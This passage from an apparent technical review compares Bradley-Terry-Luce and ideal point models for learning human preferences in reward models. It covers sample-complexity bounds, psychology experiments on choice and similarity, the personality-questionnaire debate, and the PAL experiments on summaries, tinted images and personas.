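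Random questions do much worse at this task. At least ten planes enclose a region in 10 dimensions, and the developer must ask about every one of them to be sure of the ranking. If the developer asks a random half of the 4,950 questions, the chance of including all the necessary ones is at most about one in 1,000. For that upper bound to reach one in two, the developer must ask about 93% of the questions.

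Mistaken answers make the task harder. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer may not correct them, because one person may well make the same mistake again. Jamieson and Nowak therefore propose deciding between A and B indirectly. The person compares both outputs with various others, and each output C that ranks below A and above B counts as a vote for A. They tested this on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals sounded, with each signal in turn serving as the ideal point. On a two-dimensional map of the signals, the method used 14.5% of the possible comparisons and got 31% of pairs wrong on average. The map itself, which they had built from all the similarity judgments, got 23% wrong.

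Most reward models do not need an exact ranking. The pairs that remain undecided longest are those whose planes pass close to the ideal point, meaning the person finds the two outputs nearly equally good. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) considers utilities that are weighted sums of known features, and separates predicting a person's answers from learning their weights. A developer can efficiently learn to predict error-free answers to further comparisons of the same kind from whatever pairs happen to be in the data. This also works for noisy answers if the features are suitably distributed and the noise leaves few pairs close to a coin toss. But for many data distributions, such pairs do not determine the weights, even if the person makes no mistakes. A developer who chooses the pairs can learn the weights efficiently too.

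Suppose the outputs in every training pair differ by 0, 1 or 2 units on each of two features. A person who values the second feature 2.1 times as much as the first gives exactly the same answers as a person who values it five times as much, because for both people the second feature decides every pair in which it differs. To tell them apart, the developer has to offer a choice between three units of the first feature and one of the second. A reward model fitted to the original pairs would predict similar pairs perfectly but could be wrong about this choice.

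### The same saving for a BTL reward

The drop from n log n to D log n comes from knowing the features, and a BTL reward that uses the same features also benefits. Jamieson and Nowak point out that their model includes linear utilities, which correspond to an ideal point very far away. Every ranking that a weighted sum of the 10 features can produce is therefore among the model's 10^30 rankings, and finding it takes no more answers in the worst case than finding a ranking under the full model.

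The n log n figure applies to a BTL model that gives each output its own separately fitted score. Such a model has 99 unknowns for 100 outputs, since one score can be set to zero. A BTL reward that is a weighted sum of 10 features has 10 unknowns however many outputs there are. Comparing the sample sizes needed by an ideal point model with features and a BTL model without them would therefore mostly measure the benefit of using features.

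Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors that govern how efficiently developers can learn from comparisons: the margin, or how decisive the preferences are, and how well the comparisons connect the outputs. Close preferences are harder to detect. If 75% of answers favour A, about 16 answers are enough to put the observed share two standard errors above one half, but if 55% favour A, it takes about 400. Connections matter most when each output has its own free score. If no chain of comparisons links two outputs, the data contain no information about which one is better. Features also link outputs, since a weight on length learned from one pair applies to all the others.

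### Locating one person

A different kind of bound applies when a developer wants to know a person's ideal point, and not only how that person ranks certain outputs. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) gives a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to locate an ideal point within a distance ε when the positions of the outputs are known. For example, the ideal point might lie in a ball of radius 1 in 10 dimensions, with ε set to 0.1. Each comparison adds a plane, and m planes can cut the ball into only so many pieces. If there are too few pieces, at least one contains two points more than 0.1 apart. This happens whenever the number of comparisons is below (2/e) · D/ε, where D is the number of dimensions. The bound is about 73.6 in this example, so no fixed set of 73 comparisons can guarantee the desired accuracy for every possible ideal point.

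They also prove that randomly drawn pairs achieve this accuracy with a number of comparisons that grows like D/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Without noise, halving the error therefore takes about twice as many comparisons. The result describes a rate of growth and isn't meant for planning a survey, because with the constant in the proof, a 95% guarantee in the example would require about 1.2 million comparisons.

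The outputs also need a suitable spread. If they all lie close to the centre of the ball, the bisecting planes also pass close to the centre, and the answers give the direction of the ideal point from the centre but not its distance. If the outputs are too spread out, many planes miss the ball, and the answers to those comparisons are known in advance.

Massimino and Davenport model noise as a random shift of the person's ideal point before each comparison. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 10 coordinates, their bound implies that, on average, at most 22% of the answers will differ from those of a fixed ideal point. With errors like these, there may be no position that agrees with every answer, so the developer has to look for one that contradicts few of them. This works because the share of random comparisons on which two positions disagree is roughly proportional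 to the distance between them. The sampling error in the measured share falls with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

The developer can do substantially better by adapting the questions to earlier answers. Massimino and Davenport's scheme adjusts the centre and spread of the outputs as answers come in, so that later planes pass closer to where the ideal point is likely to be.

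### Learning the metric as well

These bounds assume that the developer knows how to measure distance. Learning the metric adds one unknown weight for each feature and one for each pair of features, so 10 features add 10 + 45 = 55 weights. The weights on pairs let the metric represent interactions between features, which ordinary distance cannot do. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* gives the example of a person who likes a certain material in a $50 shoe but may want a different material if the shoe costs $200.

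That 2020 paper estimates the metric and the ideal point of a single person. Its method starts from an idealised case in which the developer can observe exactly how much closer one output is to the ideal than another. For any given metric, the best ideal point is then the solution of a least-squares problem, and substituting it back into the equations leaves a linear system in which only the metric is unknown. Since people only report which output they prefer, the method solves a convex problem to find a metric and a set of distances that agree with the recorded choices and satisfy the linear system as closely as possible. The ideal point can then be computed from the metric, and the developer can alternate between estimating the two to refine both.

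In the example, fitting one person's 65 unknowns (55 for the metric and 10 for the ideal point) takes at least 65 measurements, even if they are exact. *One for All* proves how N people who share a metric can divide the measurements needed to find their 55 + 10N unknowns. The minimum average per person is 15.5 measurements for 10 people, 10.6 for 100 and 10.1 for 1,000. Each person still has to supply at least 10, because other people's answers don't reveal their ideal point. The developer also needs at least 66 different outputs, or 8.4 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

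For noisy choices, *One for All* limits the excess loss, which is the difference between the average loss of the fitted model on new comparisons and the lowest loss that the model could achieve. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is the square root of

(D² + ND) / (total number of answers)

The D² term is for learning the metric, and the ND term is for learning the ideal points. Once N is about as large as D, the metric requires no more answers from each person than their own ideal point does, so order D answers per person are enough. Chen and colleagues cite this result with the stricter condition that N be of order D². *One for All* states that condition in a different theorem, for metrics that depend on only r directions. In that case, order r answers per person are enough, and the paper suggests that order D people should be enough there too.

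The same paper compares shared and separate metrics on the real preferences of 48 people, who chose between pairs of 37 colours. The three features were lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. Learning a metric predicted choices markedly better than using ordinary distance in a colour space designed to match human perception. When each person contributed fewer than about 20 pairs, a shared metric predicted slightly better than a separate metric for each person. With many more pairs, separate metrics were better. A separate metric has only six unknowns here, so one person can soon compare enough pairs to fit it. This would not be feasible with hundreds of features.

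### What prototypes save

Chen and colleagues prove that PAL's K shared prototypes reduce the number of answers needed from people in the training data. Their Theorem 1 limits the excess loss on new pairs to the square root of

(D² + KD + KN) / (Nm)

again up to constants and logarithms, where m is the number of answers per person. KD stands for the prototypes and KN for everybody's weights. In the example, the numerator divided by N is 3.1, compared with 10.1 for separate ideal points. The bound therefore requires about a third as many answers per person for the same guarantee. If N is at least of order D², the shared terms become negligible and the requirement is of order K.

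That condition is easy to meet with 10 features, but with 4,096 it would take about 17 million people. With 4,096 features and 1,000 people, using three prototypes reduces the numerator divided by N by only a fifth, from about 20,900 to about 16,800. Nearly all of what remains comes from the D² term for the metric. These are upper bounds, so a fit may succeed with much less data, especially if only a few directions in the embedding matter.

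Theorem 2 covers people who were not in the training data. For a new person who answers m questions, it limits the excess loss to the order of

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m)

The part with N is the error from learning the metric and the prototypes from a sample of people. More answers from the same people do not reduce it, because they give no information about the rest of the population. The part with m is the error from estimating the new person's weights. It depends on K but not on D, which is the theoretical reason to expect PAL to adapt to a new person after a few questions. The theorem assumes that each person in the training data also answered m questions.

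In the example, the part of the bound that depends on N is 0.44 before constants. With the theorem's constants and a loss whose slope is at most 1, it is 7.8. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for 1,000 people, and reducing this part to 0.1 would take about 6.2 million people. The theorem is evidence for how the error changes with N, m and K, but it doesn't predict PAL's accuracy on a given dataset.

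Both theorems assume that the map f is linear, that outputs are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and does not change too steeply. The conditions on the loss are mild because rewards here are bounded. Linearity is a stronger assumption, since PAL's experiments use a two-layer network. The theorems apply to the parameters that fit the training data best, which gradient descent may not find.

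Assuming that outputs lie on the unit sphere does not harm predictions, but it makes the ideal points impossible to recover. The squares of each output's coordinates add up to one, so adding the same constant to the metric's weight on each single feature changes no prediction if the pseudo-ideal points stay the same. It does change the ideal points implied by the metric.

The table counts the unknown numbers for each kind of model in the example.

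| Model | Shared unknowns | Unknowns per person |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled BTL, a free score for each output | 99 | 0 |
| Pooled BTL, weighted sum of features | 10 | 0 |
| Ideal points, known metric | 0 | 10 |
| Ideal points, learned metric | 55 | 10 |
| PAL-A, linear map, three prototypes | 85 | 2 |
| LoRe, linear map, three shared rewards | 30 | 2 |

Three weights that add up to one count as two unknowns. By this count, the ideal point model needs no fewer comparisons than personal BTL rewards on the same features, and its metric adds 55 unknowns.

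### When each person answers little

When each person has their own ideal point, a large population cannot make up for too few answers per person. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* proves that if each person answers D or fewer questions about outputs in general position, the answers contain no information about the metric, even with infinitely many people. This holds even if people report exactly how much closer one output is than another. Each person adds D unknown coordinates and at most D equations, so for any metric the developer assumes, each person has a pseudo-ideal point that reproduces all of their answers.

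In the example, 10 answers from each of a million people would not be enough to tell whether length matters more than formality. With exact measurements and well-chosen pairs, 11 answers from each of 55 people would determine the whole metric.

The impossibility proof is compatible with Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues, under which fewer than D answers per person can be enough. The proof assumes each person's ideal point can be anywhere, and prototypes restrict where it can be. If all 1,000 ideal points must be mixtures of the same three prototypes, a metric that fits the answers only with ideal points elsewhere is ruled out. This restriction is an assumption about people, and if it is wrong, the learned metric may be wrong too.

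The fit can also need fewer answers per person if many outputs lie on lines or planes within the feature space. When comparing outputs on a line, a person chooses as if their ideal point were on that line too, even if it is elsewhere, so the developer has only one coordinate to estimate for that person. Two answers per person are then enough to start learning how distance works along the line. Each line gives one linear equation for the 55 numbers in the metric, so the developer needs at least 55 lines in different directions to solve for them. In simulations with 10 features, 80 lines and noisy choices, this method recovered the metric well from as few as two answers per person, given enough people per line. It failed when the outputs were scattered too far from the lines. A developer might try to create such data by having a language model vary one property of a reply at a time, although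 the embeddings of those replies may not lie on a line.

A developer may want to know only how ideal points are distributed in the population. In one dimension, one answer per person is enough if people answer without noise and the positions of the replies are known. Suppose that 30% of one random group prefer a 100-word reply to a 200-word one, and 55% of another random group prefer a 200-word reply to a 300-word one. Then 30% of people have an ideal length below 150 words and 55% have one below 250, so 25% have one between 150 and 250 words.

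In two dimensions, one answer per person is no longer enough. If half of one group choose the shorter of two replies and half of another group choose the more formal of two replies, the tastes for brevity and formality could be unrelated, with a quarter of people in each of the four combinations. Or everyone who wants short replies could also want formal ones, while everyone else wants long, informal ones. A developer can tell these populations apart by asking each person both questions.

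The averages in these bounds can be misleading for real datasets, because the theorems of Chen and colleagues assume that everyone answers the same number of questions. Chen and colleagues note that in existing datasets a small fraction of people provides a disproportionate amount of the data. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people in the example answer 305 questions each and the other 950 answer five each. The average is 20, twice the number of features, but with separate ideal points, only the 50 people who answer 305 questions contribute to the metric.

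A pooled BTL reward can use all 20,000 answers to estimate its 10 weights, regardless of who gave them. PAL can also use the answers from annotators who gave only five each, since five answers carry some information about an annotator's two unknown weights. However, the shared map and the prototypes are fitted to all comparisons with equal weight, and 76% of those comparisons come from the 50 prolific annotators. The map and prototypes may therefore suit these annotators better than the other 950.

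## Experiments and questionnaires on human choice

Psychologists tested both models on people long before developers fitted them to text. They mostly used simple items, such as greys, colours, gambles and short statements. An experimenter can measure how dark a grey is without asking anyone what they like, and can show one person the same pair many times. Preference datasets for language models rarely include such independent measurements or repeated judgements.

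### Shades of grey

In 1958 Coombs tested whether people choose less consistently between two shades of grey when the shades lie on opposite sides of their ideal than when both lie on the same side. Models with a random ideal point predict this difference.

To see why, suppose the shades are numbered from 0 (white) to 20 (black) and a person's ideal is 10 on average. Shade 14 is then 4 steps from the ideal, and shades 16 and 4 are both 6 steps from it. If the ideal briefly moves to 9, shade 14 is 5 steps away and shade 16 is 7, so shade 14 is still two steps closer than shade 16. But shade 4 is now also 5 steps away, so shade 14 is no longer closer than shade 4.

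Suppose also that the ideal and the perceived darkness of each shade vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one step. The difference between the two shades' distances from the ideal then has a standard deviation of 1.41 steps when both shades are on the same side of the ideal and 2.45 steps when they are on opposite sides. The person therefore picks shade 14 over shade 16 about 92% of the time, but over shade 4 only about 79% of the time.

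If the person likes shades 16 and 4 equally, a BTL model must give them the same score, so it cannot produce both numbers. An ideal point model with a fixed ideal and a logistic link cannot produce them either, because its probabilities depend only on the distances of 4 and 6 steps. Coombs found that choices were less consistent when the greys were on opposite sides of the ideal, which is evidence against both models and for an ideal that varies.

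The test depends on locating each person's ideal correctly, and the ideal can only be inferred from that person's own choices. People may also find similar items easier to compare, in which case the greys would show the same pattern without any variation in the ideal. On a line, two items at given distances from the ideal are always further apart if they lie on opposite sides of the ideal. Shades 14 and 4, for example, are ten steps apart, while shades 14 and 16 are two steps apart.

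### Similarity and the single score

Tversky and Russo tested the role of similarity directly in 1969. They examined a condition called substitutability, under which two options that tie must do equally well against any third option. Every model with one score per option implies substitutability, because tied options have equal scores. A violation therefore rules out all models of this kind, not only the logistic one. Tversky and Russo also proved the converse, that substitutability implies a model with one score per option.

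In their experiment, people judged which of two geometric figures had the larger area. For example, a rectangle of 4 by 10 is easy to compare with one of 4 by 9.5, because only the heights differ. Either is harder to compare with a rectangle of 6.5 by 6, whose area lies between theirs. People discriminated better between figures of similar shape, contrary to substitutability.

Questions about area have a correct answer, so differences in taste can't explain this result. The result contradicts the assumption that the probability of a choice is a fixed function of the two options' scores. It is still consistent with a shared ordering, since everyone may agree that 40 is more than 38 and still make more mistakes on some pairs than on others.

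Rumelhart and Greeno (1971) studied the same question for preferences. They collected the data that Carroll and De Soete later reanalysed, in which students chose between pairs of celebrities. There were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, so some pairs were much more alike than others. The nine celebrities form 36 pairs, and Luce's model has only eight free scores to fit the choices.

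Rumelhart and Greeno compared Luce's model with one by the psychologist Frank Restle, in which features that both options share cancel out before the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = m(A only) / (m(A only) + m(B only))

Here m(A only) is the total value of the features that A has and B lacks. Suppose two politicians have total values of 3 and 2, of which 1.5 comes from features they share. Luce's ratio gives the first a 60% chance of being chosen. Restle's model removes the shared 1.5 from both, leaving 1.5 and 0.5, so the first has a 75% chance. If the same values belonged to a politician and an athlete with nothing in common, both models would give 60%. Luce's model fitted the students' choices poorly, and Restle's fitted them considerably better.

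The celebrity data are pooled, however, and pooling can produce a similarity effect even when every individual follows a BTL model. Suppose every student's utility for politician A is 1 higher than for politician B. Relative to a film star with utility 0, half of the students value A at 3.5 and B at 2.5, and the other half value A at −2.5 and B at −3.5. Each student then chooses A over B with probability 0.73. Over the whole group, A beats the film star 52% of the time and the film star beats B 52% of the time. Multiplying these odds, as Luce's product rule requires, predicts that A beats B only 55% of the time.

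So Rumelhart and Greeno's result contradicts a BTL model that gives each celebrity one score for the whole group, but it doesn't show whether the link function or the assumption of shared utilities is wrong. Tversky and Russo's result, where taste played no part, points to the link function, though both could be wrong.

*Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) proposes an economic theory in which a comparison becomes easier as the difference in value grows relative to the dissimilarity of the options. The wandering ideal point model uses the same kind of ratio, dividing a difference in utility by the distance between the items. In that model, people want different things at different moments, whereas in Shubatt and Yang's theory, a person's values stay the same and mistakes come from the effort of weighing one feature against another, which is unnecessary for features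 the options share.

In their theory, a comparison is also easier when one option comes close to dominating the other, meaning it is at least as good in every respect. They derive measures of difficulty for options with several attributes, lotteries, and choices between sooner and later payments. In experimental data on binary choices, these measures predict errors, inconsistent answers and how unsure people are of their own decisions. So a developer who sees annotators disagree about two very different replies can't assume that they have different tastes, because the replies may just be hard to compare.

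### Circular preferences

Some choices contradict the ideal point model as well. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that under suitable conditions people's preferences form predictable cycles. His best-known experiment used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Tversky displayed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win.

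Most of the eight students in Tversky's experiment tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series. When the gambles came from opposite ends, the difference in chances was obvious, and they chose the one more likely to win. They therefore preferred the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but preferred the last to the first. Tversky had selected these eight from a larger group because they showed such tendencies in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that circular preferences occur but not that they are common.

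A model that gives each gamble a single score can't produce such a circle of preferences, whatever link function it uses. A model with a fixed ideal point can't either, because it ranks the gambles by their distance from that point. The wandering ideal point model also rules the circle out, because it implies moderate stochastic transitivity. The circle therefore doesn't help to choose between the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and ideal point models.

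Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that much of the evidence for circular preferences is compatible with people who have a consistent ranking at every moment but whose ranking changes over time. If a person ranks three options as ABC, BCA or CAB a third of the time each, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in two thirds of comparisons. Varying preferences can therefore explain circular choices, but they must vary more irregularly than a normally distributed ideal point would allow.

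Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), reviewing research on similarity and decision making, describe utility and psychological distance as two versions of a "common currency" into which people were thought to convert whatever they compared. Behavioural research soon showed that both ideas had limits. For example, Tversky found in 1977 that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea, whereas a distance must be the same in both directions. An ideal point model replaces a single score with a distance, so the limits of distance apply to it.

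### The dispute over personality questionnaires

Questionnaire researchers have debated a closely related issue with much larger samples. Respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "I am organized". Under a dominance model, people agree if their level of the trait is above a threshold that depends on the statement, so very organised people agree most often. Under an ideal point model, people agree if the statement is close to their own position, so a very organised person may reject a statement that describes moderate tidiness. A low score can then mean that the person has either much less or much more of the trait than the statement describes.

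The two models' predictions differ clearly only for statements in the middle of the scale. In the table, the ideal point model's probability of agreement is exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between the person and the statement.

| Statement and model | Person at −2 | Person at 0 | Person at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle statement (at 0), ideal point | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Extreme statement (at 4), ideal point | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
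| Extreme statement, dominance | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

The dominance model in the last row is a logistic curve, σ(1.2t − 1.9), where t is the person's position. It matches the ideal point model almost exactly for the extreme statement, but no rising curve could match the first row.

In *Examining assumptions about item responding in personality assessment*, Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2006) fitted two ideal point models and two dominance models to answers to the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire, a widely used commercial test. The ideal point models fitted the items as well as the dominance models or better. They explain that ideal point models can reproduce the steadily rising curve of a dominance model but do not require it. This flexibility weakens the result as evidence, because a more flexible model will tend to fit at least as well even when people are using a threshold.

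A good fit matters in practice only if it improves measurement. In *Constructing Personality scales under the Assumptions of an Ideal Point*, Chernyshenko, Stark and colleagues built scales for orderliness from one large pool of statements in three ways: with classical test theory, a dominance model and an ideal point model. The ideal point approach gave more flexibility in creating scales without making the scores less valid. This supports allowing ideal points, though less strongly than a gain in validity would.

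In *75 Years After Likert* (2010), Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark argued that people answer any question requiring introspection by comparing themselves with the statement, so researchers should always use ideal point models. In one of several published replies, *If Thurstone Was Right, What Happens When We Factor Analyze Likert Scales?* (2010), Spector and Brannick agreed that the ideal point model can describe ratings of attitude and personality better than the dominance model.

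Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, in *Issues not to be overlooked in the dominance versus ideal point controversy*, think that people sometimes compare themselves with a position, but not always. Often they compare themselves with a threshold, depending on the trait and the wording. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares agree that only middle statements can distinguish the two, such as "My life has had about equal amounts of ups and downs". But good middle statements are hard to write. Someone who owns no organiser cannot sensibly answer a statement about struggling to keep one up to date, and the answer to "My room neatness is about average" depends on whose rooms the respondent has in mind.

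Brown and Maydeu-Olivares also argue that a peak in the answers need not come from an ideal point. Their example is "I enjoy chatting quietly with a friend at a café". The most outgoing people may disagree because they prefer livelier company, and the least outgoing because they lack the warmth to enjoy the chat. Agreement then peaks in the middle of an extraversion scale, although the statement works as a threshold item on two traits, introversion and warmth. They conclude that fit alone cannot separate the two models and that theory has to guide the choice. In their own work, they inspect the wording first. If a questionnaire mixes both types of statement, they fit an ideal point model and then a dominance model for comparison. They start with the ideal point model because a threshold statement resembles an ideal point statement positioned beyond nearly all respondents.

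The setting can also change how people answer. *Do Applicants and Incumbents Respond to Personality Items Similarly?* compared 1,509 job applicants with 1,568 people already in work on 90 items from a version of the same questionnaire. The hypothesis was that applicants' answers would fold less at high levels of a trait, so applicants with a lot of the trait would be less likely to reject a moderate statement. An ideal point analysis found that 50 of the items worked differently in the two groups. That count alone doesn't confirm the hypothesis, since items can differ in other ways, but it suggests that a curve fitted to answers given for one purpose may not fit answers given for another.

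Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite a 2001 result by Tsai and Böckenholt that choices between two statements cannot show whether the items follow an ideal point or a dominance model. This is the most important point for reward models. The algebra of squared distances makes this result plausible. Suppose a dominance model gives a statement the utility c + w·z, where z is the person's position and c and w are the statement's own constant and weights. An ideal point model can place the statement at w/2 and add one extra coordinate on which all people are at zero. The statement's value on that coordinate lowers its utility equally for everyone, so the researcher can choose that value to reproduce c, up to a constant common to all statements. Both models then predict the same choices.

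This equivalence holds only if the researcher can freely choose the statements' positions. Coombs's greys had a known order from light to dark, so a person who chose a medium grey over both a lighter and a darker one showed that their preference peaked partway along that scale. A reward model learns a map from text to positions, which restores much of the freedom that Tsai and Böckenholt's result requires.

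### Colour preferences

The main test of learned-metric methods on human taste outside language models is the colour comparison in *One for All*, which uses data collected by the psychologists Palmer and Schloss. Each of the 48 participants saw every pair of the 37 colours in both orders, giving 1,332 answers. The analysis held out 1,032 of each person's answers for testing and used up to 300 others for training, over 30 random splits.

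The three versions in the comparison all gave each person an ideal point. They differed in the metric:

| Version | Numbers to estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance in the colour space | 144 | Clearly the least accurate |
| One learned metric for everyone | 150 | Slightly ahead with fewer than 20 pairs per person |
| A learned metric for each person | 432 | Ahead with many pairs per person |

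The plotted accuracies range from roughly 52% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The learned metric gave the most weight to lightness, so differences in lightness influenced people's choices more than equally visible differences in hue. An earlier analysis by Palmer and Schloss had suggested the same.

An accuracy of 64% is hard to judge without knowing how consistent people were. Participants saw each pair in both orders, so the data can show how often their two answers agreed. If each person chose their preferred colour of a pair 64% of the time, the answers would agree only 54% of the time, and no method could predict choices with more than 64% accuracy. If they chose it 90% of the time, the answers would agree 82% of the time, and the model would be missing most of what could be predicted. *One for All* does not make this check and compares the methods only with each other.

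The comparison also lacks a pooled BTL score for each colour and a linear model with personal weights. Adding six shared numbers improved predictions for 48 people, which is good evidence that the measure of distance matters, but the comparison can't show that people have ideal colours. Palmer and Schloss's own theory is that people like the colours of things they like. Someone who likes both clear water and ripe oranges might then have two favourite regions in the colour space, and a single ideal point would fall between them.

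Massimino and Davenport cite two earlier studies as evidence that ideal points capture behaviour more accurately than low-rank factorisation, the idea behind LoRe. They say this is because too much of an attribute can be as undesirable as too little. They note that the advantage disappears when the points lie on a sphere.

### Long texts

Annotators who compare two replies from a language model judge them by both quality and personal taste. Nearly everyone prefers more accuracy, but people may each prefer a certain length and level of formality. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's treatment of mixed questionnaires suggests that one model could handle both kinds of preference. A person's ideal length can lie within the range of the replies while their ideal accuracy lies far beyond it, which makes the model nearly linear in accuracy. Estimating the ideal length requires replies that are too long for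 the person and replies that are too short, just as a questionnaire needs statements from the middle of the scale.

A preference that peaks at a certain length may still be the café problem in another form. Suppose a reader values completeness, which grows with length at a decreasing rate, and dislikes the effort of reading. With length L in hundreds of words, let the utility be 4√L − L. Replies of 100, 400 and 900 words are then worth 3, 4 and 3, so the reader likes 400 words best. But this preferred length isn't fixed. On a simpler question, where completeness adds only 2√L, the same reader likes 100 words best. An ideal point model with a fixed ideal length would be wrong on at least one of the two prompts, while a model with separate features for completeness and effort could be right on both.

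The similarity experiments are relevant to datasets in which one reply is an edited copy of the other. If annotators choose the corrected version of a reply over the original 90% of the time, BTL fits a score gap of about 2.2 between them. If the original ties with a third reply that takes a different approach, BTL predicts that the corrected version will beat the third reply 90% of the time too. Tversky and Russo's results suggest that the advantage would be much smaller. A developer could measure it directly by collecting some comparisons of each edited reply with an unrelated one.

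## Tests with simulated or constructed disagreement

When researchers build disagreement into a dataset, they know what each person wants and can check a reward model's predictions against it. Chen and colleagues tested PAL this way on simulated points, summaries, images and short statements. Most of these tests compare PAL with a model that uses one reward function for everyone. Such comparisons can show that learning people's preferences separately helps, but not that those preferences follow an ideal point model.

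### Simulated ideal points

In the numerical simulations of Chen and colleagues, each person has an ideal point, which is either one of several shared prototypes or a weighted average of them. The prototypes and the items are drawn from the same normal distribution, so the ideal points lie among the items. Each person always picks the item nearer their ideal point, with distances measured after a linear map that PAL-A has to learn. The answers contain no noise, so a perfect model would predict all of them.

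In one run, 100 people shared three prototypes in two dimensions, and each answered 100 comparisons. PAL-A's accuracy on new pairs depended on how many prototypes it could use.

| Prototypes in the model | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2% |
| 2 | 84.0% |
| 3 | 91.3% |

With a single prototype, PAL-A placed it near the centre of the three true ones. Accuracy was still well above chance, probably because all three groups rejected items far from the centre. With two prototypes, PAL-A placed one close to a true prototype and the other between the remaining two. With three, it placed each close to a true one. When people's ideals were weighted averages of the prototypes, using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. PAL-A needed about 40 comparisons from a new person to predict their choices about as well as those of people in the training data.

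These simulations show that PAL-A can find ideal points where they exist. They do not show how much the distance formula contributes, because they include no linear model with personal weights. Such a model could do quite well even here. In the two-dimensional simulation, if the true map leaves distances unchanged, a rule that always picks the item further in the direction of a person's ideal would be right about 86% of the time for someone whose ideal is at a typical distance from the centre. PAL-A with two prototypes was less accurate than that.

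### Summaries relabelled by length

For text, Chen and colleagues used a version of Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Li and colleagues had prepared this version to test personalised DPO (P-DPO), which adapts a language model to each known user. They kept the ten annotators who had given the most answers, but replaced those answers so that the majority of the ten always prefer the longer summary and the rest always prefer the shorter one.

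To test PAL on new users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other annotators, randomly assigned 70% to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled their comparisons to match. PAL used two prototypes and fitted each new user's weights to ten answers. The Large versions of PAL have about 350 million parameters, and the DPO models have 6.7 billion.

| Model | Seen users | New users |
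|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, separate users | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-A-Large | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B-Large | 92.8% | 91.6% |

On seen users, PAL-B-Large is only 1.7 points ahead of the better P-DPO model, and its results have a standard deviation of about one point over five runs. On new users, the gap is 36 points. This larger gap measures the value of adapting to a new person at all, because PAL learns from ten of each new user's answers while P-DPO treats all new users alike.

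The pooled baseline, ordinary DPO, is also weak: it is right only 55.4% of the time. If the new users contribute equally to the test, a rule that always picks the longer summary is right about 70% of the time, because 70% of them prefer longer summaries. PAL's lead over that rule on new users would be about 22 points.

Changing the number of prototypes within PAL measures the value of personalisation more cleanly. With one prototype, everyone has to share a reward, and PAL-A-Large reaches 61.3% on seen users and PAL-B-Large 60.0%. Adding a second prototype raises these figures by 29 and 33 points. The model, data and training procedure stay the same, so almost all of the gain must come from letting the two groups differ.

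The hard part of this task for PAL is learning from the text that summary length decides every comparison. After that, personalizing the model is easy, because one answer and the lengths of the summaries are enough to place a user in the right group.

### Colour filters and personas

Chen and colleagues created Pick-a-Filter by building a similar conflict into Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two AI-generated images. They divided 234 users into two equal groups, one assumed to like cold tones and the other warm tones. In half of the altered pairs, they added the group's favourite tint (blue or red) to the image the user had chosen. In the other half, they added the disliked tint to the rejected image, so the assumed tint preference always matches the original choice.

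With every pair altered, PAL-B-Tiny predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a reward model that scores images the same way for everyone. The design of the dataset largely explains this difference. A blue tint marks the winner for one group and the loser for the other, and the two groups supply nearly equal numbers of training pairs. A model that ignores the user's group therefore learns almost nothing from the tint and has to rely on the rest of the image. If the group is known, the tint alone is enough to predict every choice.

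The Persona experiments use statements that Anthropic wrote to express particular personalities. Each simulated user has one interest, such as art, literature or mathematics, and answers yes or no to whether they agree with a statement. There are between two and six interests, with 10,000 users for each. With enough answers per user, the accuracy of both PAL-A and PAL-B on seen users rises towards 100% as the number of prototypes approaches the number of interests.

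New users in these experiments need to give more answers when the model has more prototypes, because each prototype adds a weight to estimate. Increasing PAL-B's learned space from 4 dimensions to 64 makes little difference. PAL-A does well here with a frozen foundation model, so its near-chance accuracy on the summaries with a frozen OPT-350M does not mean that the distance formula fails in general.

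### Personalisation and geometry

In these constructed datasets, a personalised model differs from a pooled one in two ways. It lets preferences vary between people, and it assumes a certain geometry, meaning a rule for how preference depends on an output's position. If the personalised model does better, the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible, and a linear model with personal weights might have done just as well.

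The planted preferences make this likely, because none of the three datasets contains a user who wants a medium amount of something. A user who always wants a longer summary has no ideal length within the data. A linear model can represent this user with just a positive weight on length, and a user who wants shorter summaries with a negative one. A weight on warm colours works the same way in Pick-a-Filter. In Persona, a linear model needs one shared reward for each interest.

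The best results on the summaries come from PAL-B, which is linear in learned features for a given user and prompt. PAL-A, which uses an actual distance, is 3 points worse on seen users and 18 points worse on new ones. Too few answers can't explain the gap on new users, because PAL-A-Large reaches only 74.4% on them even after 100 answers from each. PAL's success on this dataset therefore doesn't support the distance formula, but the gap is only weak evidence against distances in general, since a preference for longer or shorter summaries suits a linear model and the two variants also handle the prompt differently.

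### LoRe against PAL

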